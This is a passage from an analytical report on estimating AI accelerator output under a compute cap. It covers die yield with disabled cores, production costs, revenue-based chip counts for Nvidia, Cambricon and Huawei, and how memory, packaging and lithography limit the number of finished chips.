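The yield models assume that one defect ruins a die, but an AI chip can still be usable with a defect because most of its die consists of many copies of the same processing unit, or core. If a defect hits one core, the manufacturer can switch that core off and sell the chip. Most of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips ship with some of their computing units disabled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

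The effect on yield can be large. The photographs of the 910B's die show 25 AI cores. Suppose that these cores take up 60% of the area and that any defect in the remaining 40% is fatal. At 0.14 defects per cm² under the Poisson model, the calculation goes as follows:

- The chance that the shared 40% has no defect is 69%.
- The chance that all 25 cores are good is 57%, which gives the usual yield of 39% (0.69 × 0.57).
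- The chance that at most one core is bad is 89%, so a manufacturer that accepts one bad core gets a yield of 62%.
- With two bad cores allowed, the yield is 68%.

Allowing one disabled core adds 23 percentage points to the yield, and allowing a second adds only 6 more, because defects in the shared part of the die soon become the limit. In the 910C example, a 62% yield would raise yearly output from 2.65 million accelerators to about 4.1 million. If every die ran with 24 of its 25 cores, each accelerator would have about 4% less computing power, but total computing power would still rise by half.

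The gain is greatest for processes with the most defects. At 0.5 defects per cm², allowing one bad core raises the yield from 3.6% to 11%, and allowing two raises it to 18%. The standard formulas therefore understate usable output most for the least mature producers.

The meaning of "yield" depends on which dies count as passing. CSIS counts only dies with unimpaired performance and puts those that work at reduced performance in a separate group of unknown size. Inspectors would need the fab's sorting rules and the number of dies in each grade. They would also need each grade's rated speed, because a cap measured in H100e should count a chip with disabled cores at its actual speed.

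The sorting rules also determine which dies the fab treats as waste. CSIS reports little demand for Huawei's degraded chips, so the company may have had little reason to package the worst of them. A party under a cap might well want them, and could later turn dies recorded as rejects into working accelerators. Rejected dies should therefore stay in the accounts until inspectors certify their destruction, as with retired chips.

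## Using production cost and wafer price as evidence

Outsiders often know more about a chipmaker's finances than about its factories, because listed companies must publish their revenue but few people outside a fab know its defect density. Analysts treat a budget as a ceiling on the number of chips a country can afford, divide a company's revenue by the price of a chip to estimate how many it sold, and read a high price as a sign of low yield. The revenue method works fairly well for companies with audited accounts. But a budget seldom limits a state that badly wants chips, and analysts can infer almost nothing about yield from price alone.

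### What an accelerator costs to make

An estimator can build up the cost of an accelerator from its parts:

cost = (logic dies × wafer price ÷ good dies per wafer + memory) ÷ packaging yield + packaging + other parts and testing

Dividing by packaging yield spreads the cost of the dies and memory in failed packages over the accelerators that work.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of one of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. The last row is the $6,400 minus the other four rows.

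| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The logic figure is easy to reproduce. Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a die yield of 40% to 70%, most likely 60%. By the standard formula, about 65 dies of 800 mm² fit on a wafer. At a 60% yield, about 39 of them work, so each working die costs about $436 and two cost about $870. The memory figure is for 192 gigabytes at about $15 per gigabyte.

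The packaging figures are less certain. Epoch AI found no price for packaging a B200, so it estimated how much of TSMC's packaging revenue came from Nvidia and divided that by the expected number of Blackwell chips. The cost of failed packages could range from $420 to $1,700, because the packaging yield could be between 65% and 95%. The total leaves out research, software and Nvidia's profit.

Logic is a small part of the cost of other accelerators too. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips combined, while logic stayed at 13% to 14%. Die yield, which is what outsiders most want to know about a Chinese fab, therefore affects only about a seventh of the component cost of these chips.

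### Wafer prices at TSMC and SMIC

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components dataset uses these prices for a 300 mm wafer from TSMC:

| Node | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $17,500 | $16,000 to $19,000 |
| 4 nm | $18,500 | $16,000 to $20,000 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $17,000 to $22,000 |

These prices are estimates, because large customers negotiate their own terms and prices vary with the product and the maturity of the process. The B200 breakdown uses $17,000 for a 4 nm wafer, 8% less than the middle figure in the table. Errors of that size have little effect on the total production cost when logic is a seventh of it.

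Newer nodes no longer make each transistor cheaper. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* models the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI die at about $5.40 on TSMC's 5 nm process and about $11 on its coming 1.6 nm process. A country that cannot make chips on nodes newer than 7 nm needs more silicon, electricity and space for the same computing power, but it does not necessarily pay more per transistor.

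SMIC is widely reported to charge 40% to 50% more than TSMC. The claim comes from a Financial Times report, which Mora dates to early February 2024 in *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips*. The report's sources for the premium were three people connected to Chinese chip design companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. They compared SMIC's prices for 5 nm and 7 nm products with TSMC's for similar nodes. SMIC was not yet mass-producing 5 nm chips at the time, and Mora writes that it missed its target of being ready by the end of 2024. The 5 nm figure must therefore describe a quoted or expected price. The 7 nm figure may well describe real sales, but it is now almost three years old.

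The claim changed as others passed it on. Wccftech's *SMIC's 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive* reported the higher price as a higher production cost. SemiWiki, a semiconductor website, carries a forecast by Park Yoo-ak of Kiwoom Securities that SMIC's 5 nm process would be 50% more expensive because of its low yield, but accounts of the original report give the premium and the yield as separate facts. The original yield claim was that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than one-third of TSMC's. A later Wccftech article about Kiwoom's data also gives one-third of TSMC's yield as a yield of 33%, which would be correct only if TSMC's yield were 100%.

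The claim that SMIC's yield is less than a third of TSMC's is also hard to reconcile with other reports from the same week. Asia Times repeats it but also reports that chip engineers think SMIC's yield might reach 50% at 7 nm. If 50% were less than a third of TSMC's yield, TSMC's would have to be above 150%. Both claims can be true only if they refer to chips of different sizes, and neither includes a die size.

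An even bigger problem is that "40–50% more" could refer to the price of a wafer or the price of a working die. Suppose SMIC gets a third as many working dies from a wafer as TSMC. If its wafers cost 40% to 50% more, each working die costs the customer 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. If instead its working dies cost 40% to 50% more, its wafers cost only about half as much as TSMC's. The two readings differ by a factor of three, and it is unclear from the retellings which one is right. The claim suggests that SMIC is expensive, but it should not be used as a wafer price in calculations.

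### Low yield wastes wafers more than money

In the worked example above, the Ascend 910C has two logic dies, a yield of 32 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 70%. If a 7 nm wafer costs a round $10,000, each good die costs about $310. Halving the die yield doubles that to $625, but the increase is small compared with the cost of the other parts. The 910C's 128 gigabytes of memory cost $1,920 at $15 per gigabyte. The table below also includes $1,100 for packaging and $500 for other parts and testing, both taken from the B200 breakdown.

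| Case | Two logic dies | Whole accelerator | Accelerators a year from 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 wafer, 32 good dies | $625 | $5,200 | 2.7 million |
| $10,000 wafer, 16 good dies | $1,250 | $6,100 | 1.3 million |
| $15,000 wafer, 16 good dies | $1,875 | $7,000 | 1.3 million |
| $10,000 wafer, 4 good dies | $5,000 | $11,500 | 0.3 million |
| As in the first row, but memory at three times the price | $625 | $10,700 | 2.7 million |

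Halving the yield halves the output but raises the cost of an accelerator by only 17%. Even at a yield of 5%, or four good dies per wafer, the cost is well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes as the price of a 910C. The cost would exceed that price only if the yield fell to about 2%. Tripling the price of memory, which is conceivable for a country that has to buy it from smugglers, raises the cost more than halving the yield does.

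Low yield can even reduce a government's total spending, because the supply of wafers limits production long before money does. The 2.7 million accelerators in the first row would cost about $14 billion, and the 1.3 million in the second about $8 billion. The components in the four American companies' AI chips cost about $52 billion in 2025. A government that considers AI chips a matter of national security could probably pay either sum. Douglas Fuller, a specialist in China's chip industry, similarly told the Financial Times of SMIC's 5 nm plans, "If money is no object, then it might happen."

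To turn a budget into a ceiling on output, inspectors should divide it by the lowest plausible cost per chip. A budget of $5 billion buys 250,000 accelerators at a market price of $20,000 each, but a state that makes them itself for $5,200 each could have about 960,000. Using the market price would therefore set the ceiling at about a quarter of what the state could make. Even $5,200 may be too high, because a wafer price normally includes a share of the cost of the fab's machines. If the state has already paid for those, each additional wafer costs it less than $10,000 in cash.

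The ceiling also depends on finding the whole budget. A state can pay for wafers through one ministry, electricity through a city government and machines through an investment fund, so the published budget of an AI programme may cover only part of the cost.

A budget is more informative about parts that a country has to buy abroad. Epoch AI considered whether Huawei could make up for China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory by smuggling ten times its expected domestic supply in 2028. At $15 per gigabyte, this would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausibly large. The world market for this memory was about $35 billion in 2025. China might be able to raise $40 billion, but sellers, shippers and banks would probably notice a secret purchase of that size.

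### Revenue divided by price

To estimate how many chips a company sold, analysts divide its revenue from a chip by the chip's average price. Most of the work goes into isolating that revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset starts with the company's reported revenue from data-centre computing, which excludes most networking equipment. It splits this among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by a range of prices from news reports and analysts.

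Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave shipment figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper accelerators (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He was counting the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so that is 3 million accelerators. The model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too low.

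The total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Huang's 7 million because the Hopper and Blackwell errors cancel. They would not cancel in a cap measured in H100e, since a Blackwell counts for more than a Hopper. Epoch AI also raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures, so the Hopper result is not a fully independent test. The 15% error for Blackwell is probably a better guide to how the method performs with a well-documented seller.

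Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips and trades on the Shanghai stock exchange, provides a Chinese test case. Its revenue rose from 1.17 billion yuan in 2024 to 6.50 billion in 2025, according to its preliminary, unaudited statement, *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026). The audited net profit in its annual report, *中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026), matches the preliminary figure exactly. The annual report also gives the number of units produced and sold, which most chip designers do not disclose.

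Cambricon sold 117,436 units in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves 110,232 of the company's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI estimates that each is equivalent to 0.26 H100s, for a total of about 29,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

An outsider who knew only that Cambricon earned 6.48 billion yuan from data-centre products would have to guess the price of its chips. News reports in September 2025 put the Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. GMT8 Press gives a range of 30,000 to 200,000 yuan for Chinese inference chips in general.

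| Price assumption | Yuan per chip | Estimated chips sold | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end for Chinese inference chips | 30,000 | 216,000 | +96% |
| Siyuan 590, average for 2024 | 46,560 | 139,000 | +26% |
| Siyuan 590, low end of 2025 reports | 60,000 | 108,000 | −2% |
| Siyuan 590, high end of 2025 reports | 80,000 | 81,000 | −27% |
| High end for Chinese inference chips | 200,000 | 32,000 | −71% |

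The method's estimate is within about a quarter of the true figure when the analyst has a current price for the right product. If the analyst has only a general idea of what Chinese chips cost, the highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest. Last year's price is also a poor guide, even for the same product. Cambricon's average price rose 26% in a year, from 46,560 to 58,760 yuan, so an outsider who assumed that unit sales had grown in line with revenue would have counted 26% too many chips.

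The figure of 46,560 yuan is uncertain. The growth rates in the annual report imply that Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024 but produced only about 25,000. Epoch AI treats the production figure as the number of Siyuan 590s and assumes that the other 13,900 units sold were cheap small chips. But both figures cover all products, so some of the difference could be accelerators made earlier and kept in stock. One independent check favours Epoch AI's reading. A single customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, and outside reports say that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of 25,000. The count for 2025 is more certain, because even if Cambricon had sold no small chips, the number of accelerators would be only 7% higher.

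An estimate based on factory supply was much less accurate. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan's analysts expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, about a quarter of the number it sold. The comparison is a little unfair, since the bank was forecasting and the revenue figure came out after the year ended. But it suggests that inspectors should look at a company's accounts before trying to model its supplier's fab.

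### Chips that nobody has sold yet

Revenue excludes chips that a company has produced but not sold, even though a compute cap covers them. Cambricon, for example, produced 127,673 units in 2025, about 10,000 more than it sold.

Accountants record unsold goods as inventory on the balance sheet, at the cost of production. When the United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. Dividing by the selling price of about $12,000 would have given only 160,000. These chips would count towards a declared stock, but an estimate based on revenue would have left them out because they had not been sold.

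Cambricon ended 2025 with about 4.9 billion yuan of inventory, far more than its cost of sales for the year. At its average cost per chip, that would equal nearly 190,000 more accelerators. Since the company had made only slightly more units than it sold, most of the inventory is probably wafers, memory and half-finished chips. Inspectors would want to see the breakdown, because a large stock of parts lets a party raise output quickly.

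### Why a price does not reveal the yield

It is tempting to reason that if a chip is expensive, the fab must be throwing most of its dies away. The price of an accelerator depends on yield roughly as follows:

price = (logic dies × wafer price ÷ (gross dies per wafer × die yield) + other costs) × (1 + markup) − subsidy

To calculate the yield, an outsider who knows the die's price and size still has to guess the wafer price, the other costs, the markup and the subsidy. The outsider also can't tell from the wafer price how large the fab's own markup is or whether the fab was subsidized.

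The markup alone can hide the effect of yield on a chip's price. Huang said in 2024 that Nvidia's B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If the die yield halved, its two logic dies would cost $900 more, or about $1,100 more after packaging losses. That increase is about 3% of the price and much smaller than the $10,000 range Huang gave.

Cambricon's price rise shows how misleading it can be to infer production cost from price. Epoch AI suggests that the price rose because Cambricon gained more buyers. In 2024 it had one major customer, which could demand a discount for trying an unproven chip. In 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China and more buyers turned to Cambricon, so it could charge more. Someone who looked only at the price might have concluded that SMIC's yield got worse that year.

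Knowing the actual production cost helps less than one might hope. According to Quartr's *Cambricon Technologies (688256) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), Cambricon made a gross profit of 3.58 billion yuan in 2025, which leaves 2.92 billion yuan of its revenue for the cost of the goods it sold. Almost all of that went on Siyuan 590s and servers containing them, so each chip cost about 26,500 yuan, or $3,800. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Suppose it has one logic die, 80 dies fit on a wafer, a wafer costs $13,000, and packaging, testing and everything else except memory comes to $1,000.

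- If memory cost $15 per gigabyte, $1,600 is left for the logic die. The wafer must then have given about 8 good dies, a yield of 10%.
- If memory cost $30 per gigabyte, only $400 is left for the die. The wafer must then have given about 32 good dies, a yield of 40%.

Plausible uncertainty about the price of memory thus changes the inferred yield by a factor of four, even when the production cost is known and the wafer price is fixed. Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The accounts are compatible with that figure, but also with a yield of about 10% or 40%.

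If the 20% figure is right, Cambricon is also good evidence that a producer can tolerate a low yield. It would be losing four out of five of its largest dies while still keeping 55% of its revenue as gross profit. Its plan to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026 depends on getting enough wafers from SMIC and enough memory.

### Producers that buy from themselves

The revenue method works for Cambricon because the company does no manufacturing. It buys from outside suppliers and sells mostly to outside customers, so each transaction is recorded in two sets of accounts. Investors and regulators also have their own reasons to want accurate figures. Inspectors could compare what Cambricon paid for wafers with what its supplier received, or its sales with its customers' purchases, much as Epoch AI did with ByteDance.

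Huawei is a harder case because its shares don't trade on any exchange, it designs its own chips, it is building its own fabs, and it can install the finished accelerators in its own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts Huawei's revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion in 2025, with about $12 billion expected in 2026. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. At the prices in Epoch's data table, $15,000 and $20,000 respectively, these chips would be worth $15 billion, twice the reported revenue.

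Either Huawei made fewer chips, or they sold for less, or many of them never produced any revenue. The prices are only assumptions, and $7.5 billion for 800,000 chips would be about $9,400 per chip. That seems low compared with what Cambricon charges. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, so buyers would have paid about $14,000 per H100e, while Cambricon's customers paid about $33,000. Huawei may give large discounts, but it is at least as likely that the revenue figure leaves out chips that Huawei kept for itself or had not yet sold, or that the production estimate is too high. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Epoch AI describes its confidence intervals for Huawei's units as "relatively unprincipled due to lack of revenue model".

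When one division of a company supplies another, the company chooses the price, known as a transfer price. Huawei could charge its chip division $2,000 or $20,000 for a wafer from one of its own fabs, and the wafer would yield the same number of good dies. Companies often set transfer prices to move profits to where they pay less tax, so even honest accounts may be poor evidence of cost. A state-owned group under a compute cap would have another reason to set them high, because a given amount of spending would then look like fewer chips.

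Subsidies distort the figures in the other direction. If a government pays for a fab's machines, the fab can sell wafers for less than they cost to make, and its customers can sell accelerators cheaply and still report a profit. An inspector who divided the fab's revenue by TSMC's wafer price would undercount its wafers. If the fab sold 200,000 wafers at a subsidised price of $5,000, its revenue would be $1 billion. If TSMC's price were $10,000, the inspector would count only 100,000 wafers.

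Payments to outside suppliers are useful evidence even when the producer is integrated. Huawei bought wafers from TSMC through a shell company for roughly $500 million. At $10,000 each, that would be 50,000 wafers, enough for 4 million gross dies of the 910C's size. Huawei reportedly obtained about 2 million dies this way, which implies a yield of about 50%, a plausible figure for TSMC. These numbers would be harder to reconcile if one were badly wrong, although a higher wafer price combined with a higher yield would fit equally well.

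Inspectors would therefore learn most from invoices for things a producer cannot make itself, such as imported memory, lithography machines and foreign wafers, and they should ask the sellers for their copies. A party that wanted to hide chips would avoid making them at a listed company like Cambricon. It would use a fab and a design team it already controlled and pay for both from budgets that no outsider audits, so clean company accounts are weak evidence that a declaration is complete.

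## Memory and packaging as limits on finished chips

A fab can make more good logic dies than the producer has memory or packaging lines for, and the extra dies then sit in storage. The scarcest input therefore sets the output:

finished accelerators = min(logic dies ÷ logic dies per accelerator, memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packages the lines can start) × packaging yield

Here "min" means the smallest of the three numbers in brackets. The Ascend 910C example above gave 7.6 million good dies a year, or 3.8 million pairs. Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose the producer can get 10 million stacks, enough for 1.25 million accelerators, and its packaging lines can start 2 million. It can then start only 1.25 million packages, and at a 70% packaging yield it finishes 875,000. The upper bound calculated from wafers alone was 2.65 million, three times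 as high. The gap can be wider. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that Huawei would make at most 300,000 910Cs in 2026 if it had only Chinese HBM, although its logic supply could support more than 5 million.

Memory and packaging were also the scarce inputs outside China. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of both the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's main process for packaging AI chips. They used only about a tenth of the advanced logic.

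The rule applies to the inputs a producer has, which can be more than it made that year. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic dies for about 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000. Dies for at least 700,000 accelerators would have been left over. If a producer with leftover dies later gets more memory, it can finish more accelerators in a year than its fabs made dies for that year. Inspectors should therefore count each input as opening inventory plus production plus net imports.

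### Epoch AI's model of Huawei in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from what memory the company can get and which accelerator each kind of memory fits. The last two columns of the table give these units in H100 equivalents (H100e), using the speeds given earlier.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | H100e per unit | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
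| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.767 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 871,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 1% higher, at 880,000 H100e. A slightly faster 910C would explain the difference. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) gave a combined speed of up to 300,000 TFLOP/s for 384 of these chips. That is 781 TFLOP/s, or 0.79 H100e, per chip, which brings the total to 880,000.

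The four rows rest on very different evidence. The 750,000 950PRs come from a news report of Huawei's shipping plans, and Epoch AI checked only that China made enough of a suitable memory. Half of the units are therefore a company target rather than an estimate calculated from memory supply. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but the match is weaker support than it looks because both numbers depend partly on Huawei's plans.

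The 80,000 accelerators with smuggled memory are the least certain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". It assumed that all revenue above the usual level at two distributors of Samsung memory came from smuggling, and divided that excess by $15 per gigabyte. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one 24-gigabyte stack, the new price is $167 per gigabyte, and the same revenue would buy memory for only about 7,000 accelerators. The right correction is probably smaller, since the broker's price includes the margins of everyone between the distributor and Shenzhen.

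The supply of logic dies almost certainly did not limit production. Making all 1.5 million accelerators would take about 5,500 wafers a month at the yields in the earlier examples and an 80% packaging yield. That is an eighth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. If yields were half as high, Huawei would still need only a quarter of that capacity.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

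The United States announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese buyers had obtained 13 million stacks by then, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung delivered 7 million in the weeks between the announcement and the deadline. These could equip 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses, more than all the accelerators Huawei made in 2025. A compute cap with a similar gap between signature and entry into force would give parties the same reason to stockpile memory, so the opening declaration should cover memory as well as chips.

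Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks that some was left for 2026, and calculates the remainder as follows:

- Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, or 166 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. With one package in five failing, these used 122 million gigabytes.
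- The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 because smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, which gives the 430,000 in the table.

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to errors in either. The 280,000 falls to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks and rises to 410,000 if it got 90%. Outsiders have no good way to tell these cases apart, but an inspector with access to the warehouse could count the stacks.

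### From memory wafers to accelerators

Without the stockpile, China depends on smuggling and on its own memory makers. The largest is CXMT, which mainly makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. An HBM stack usually contains 8 or 12 DRAM dies, so the calculation again starts with wafers:

accelerators = HBM wafers × dies per wafer × share that end up in working stacks ÷ dies per stack × producer's share ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

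Epoch AI uses estimates by SemiAnalysis that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafer starts a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as rivals such as Cambricon take more. In the model, a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

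CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December 2026, and with the five-month lag, only wafers started by July count towards 2026. If capacity grows evenly, CXMT starts about 86,000 wafers from January to July, and the last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000. The base is therefore roughly a quarter to a third of the 360,000 wafers that a full year at 30,000 a month would produce, in line with the factor of four given earlier.

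If an HBM die measures about 120 mm², the model's figure of 240,000 accelerators implies that about 24% of Chinese HBM dies end up in a working stack. With 80% of packages working, Huawei has to start 300,000 packages. Epoch AI assumes the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, which has four stacks of eight dies, so Huawei needs 9.6 million DRAM dies in working stacks. These come from about 76,500 wafers (85% of 90,000, counting XMC), or 125 per wafer, out of the roughly 530 dies that fit on each.

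Newer reporting broadly supports that yield. In October 2026, two people familiar with CXMT's plans put its HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). It is unclear whether this range covers both making the dies and stacking them. If it covers only stacking, and 70% of the dies going in were good, the overall yield is 14% to 21% and the 240,000 figure falls to between 140,000 and 210,000.

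The dates are harder to reconcile with the model. One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT to begin limited HBM3E production over the following two months. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that small-scale production had already begun. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes trial batches, with mass production possible in 2027. Memory that CXMT finishes in November or December will mostly be too late for accelerators shipping in 2026, because packaging takes place about eight weeks before an accelerator ships. Huawei could have 240,000 950DTs this year only if CXMT was already making enough of the previous generation, HBM3, by the summer. The 950DT could probably use HBM3, but Reuters' sources gave no production volumes.

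There are other signs of shortage. Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The Information also reported that Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which US rules bar both companies from selling to China. All this suggests that 240,000 is too high. Halving it would remove only about 61,000 H100e, or 7% of the 2026 total, but an error of that size would matter much more in later years, when Chinese HBM is supposed to replace the stockpile.

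For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM, giving it 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, and memory might no longer be the scarcest input. Epoch AI assumes an accelerator eight times as fast as the 950, made on a process that is perhaps 20% denser. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, each accelerator needs more than six times the 950's silicon. Huawei would then need roughly 50,000 to 75,000 logic wafers a month, close to the 80,000 projected for all of SMIC's advanced production in 2027. Inspectors who had focused on memory would have to monitor logic wafers more closely.

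### Accelerators that a memory count misses

The HBM limit does not apply to the 950PR, which uses cheaper memory that is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is half the 910C's, and a purported photograph shows its memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. An inspector who counted only HBM would miss half of the 2026 units and 44% of the 2026 computing power in Epoch AI's model.

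Huawei's Xu, by contrast, called the 950PR's memory a proprietary "low-cost HBM", and Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) notes that the company has not explained where or how the memory is made. Under an agreement that counted HBM, a party could use whichever label suited it. Defining HBM by something measurable, such as bandwidth per package, would avoid disputes over the label.

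Counting ordinary DRAM instead is not practical. The 750,000 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes, about as much as 8 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. CXMT devotes more than 90% of its DRAM wafers to products other than HBM, so Huawei's purchases could easily go unnoticed among sales to phone and computer makers. A cap measured in H100e would still count every 950PR in full, even though slow memory makes an accelerator less useful. Patel and colleagues consider slow memory unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale.

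Prices don't show which memory a chip contains either. Reuters reports that the 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September. That was a larger percentage increase than the 910C's, even though the 910C uses HBM. Ordinary memory may also have become more expensive, or buyers who could not get chips with HBM may have bought the 950PR instead.

Even for accelerators that use HBM, the number of chips depends on how much memory each one gets. Huawei lists the 950DT with 96 or 144 gigabytes at the same bandwidth. Memory for 200,000 of the larger version is enough for 300,000 of the smaller, and each version counts as 0.51 H100e. The number of stacks doesn't determine the number of chips either. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs with eight stacks each or 500,000 950DTs with four.

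The chipmaker's own accounts may also leave out some of the memory. Stan reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find HBM for the 960DT themselves. Invoices for imported memory are therefore good evidence of how many chips Huawei ships only if inspectors also have the customers' invoices. With Huawei's invoices alone, they might underestimate the number.

### Packaging capacity

Every accelerator with more than one die has to go through packaging, regardless of which memory it uses or who paid for it. A count at the packaging stage would therefore include the 950PR and chips that use memory supplied by customers.

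Epoch AI regards packaging as one of China's strengths, because firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades. It assumes in its model that memory remains the limit through 2028, and notes that its figures are upper bounds if packaging or logic runs short first. Li (2026) sees the shortage already moving into advanced packaging and testing, in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*.

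Investment in packaging is rising. JCET is putting US$1.15 billion into a new plant in Shanghai (Shen 2026, *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*), and SJ Semiconductor, another packaging firm, has started building a 10 billion yuan plant there (Li 2026, *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*). Companies might spend this money because packaging is short now or because they expect more memory later, so the spending does not show which input is scarcest.

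Even TSMC's packaging capacity is difficult to estimate from outside, because the company does not publish it. Epoch AI relies on trade reports that put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Assuming steady growth and the eight-week delay, it estimates 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for 2025's accelerators. Multiplying the final monthly rate by 12 would give about 840,000, which is 40% too high. The number of packages also depends on the size of the interposer under the dies. A 300 mm wafer fits at most 28 interposers of 2,500 mm² but only 14 of 5,000 mm². Huawei's plans for faster chips depend on larger packages, so the same packaging line would produce fewer of them each year.

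### Counting tools

Lithography scanners set a ceiling on logic wafers:

wafers per month = scanners × exposures per scanner per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month and each 7 nm wafer needs 34, ASML's figure for production without EUV. Twenty scanners could then process about 59,000 wafers a month, or 50,000 if more complex patterning takes 40 exposures per wafer. That difference is fairly small for an outside estimate, but the result is an upper limit on all wafers, including those for phones. It can also be far above actual output, as it was at the SMIC plant that was short of other tools.

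Inspectors would need to count older scanners too. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML's NXT:1980 scanner can make 7 nm chips and that ASML is allowed to sell it to China, including to some SMIC sites. They report that Chinese firms have stockpiled years' worth of equipment, so customs records include machines that may still be in storage. Import records also leave out tools made in China, where Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier.

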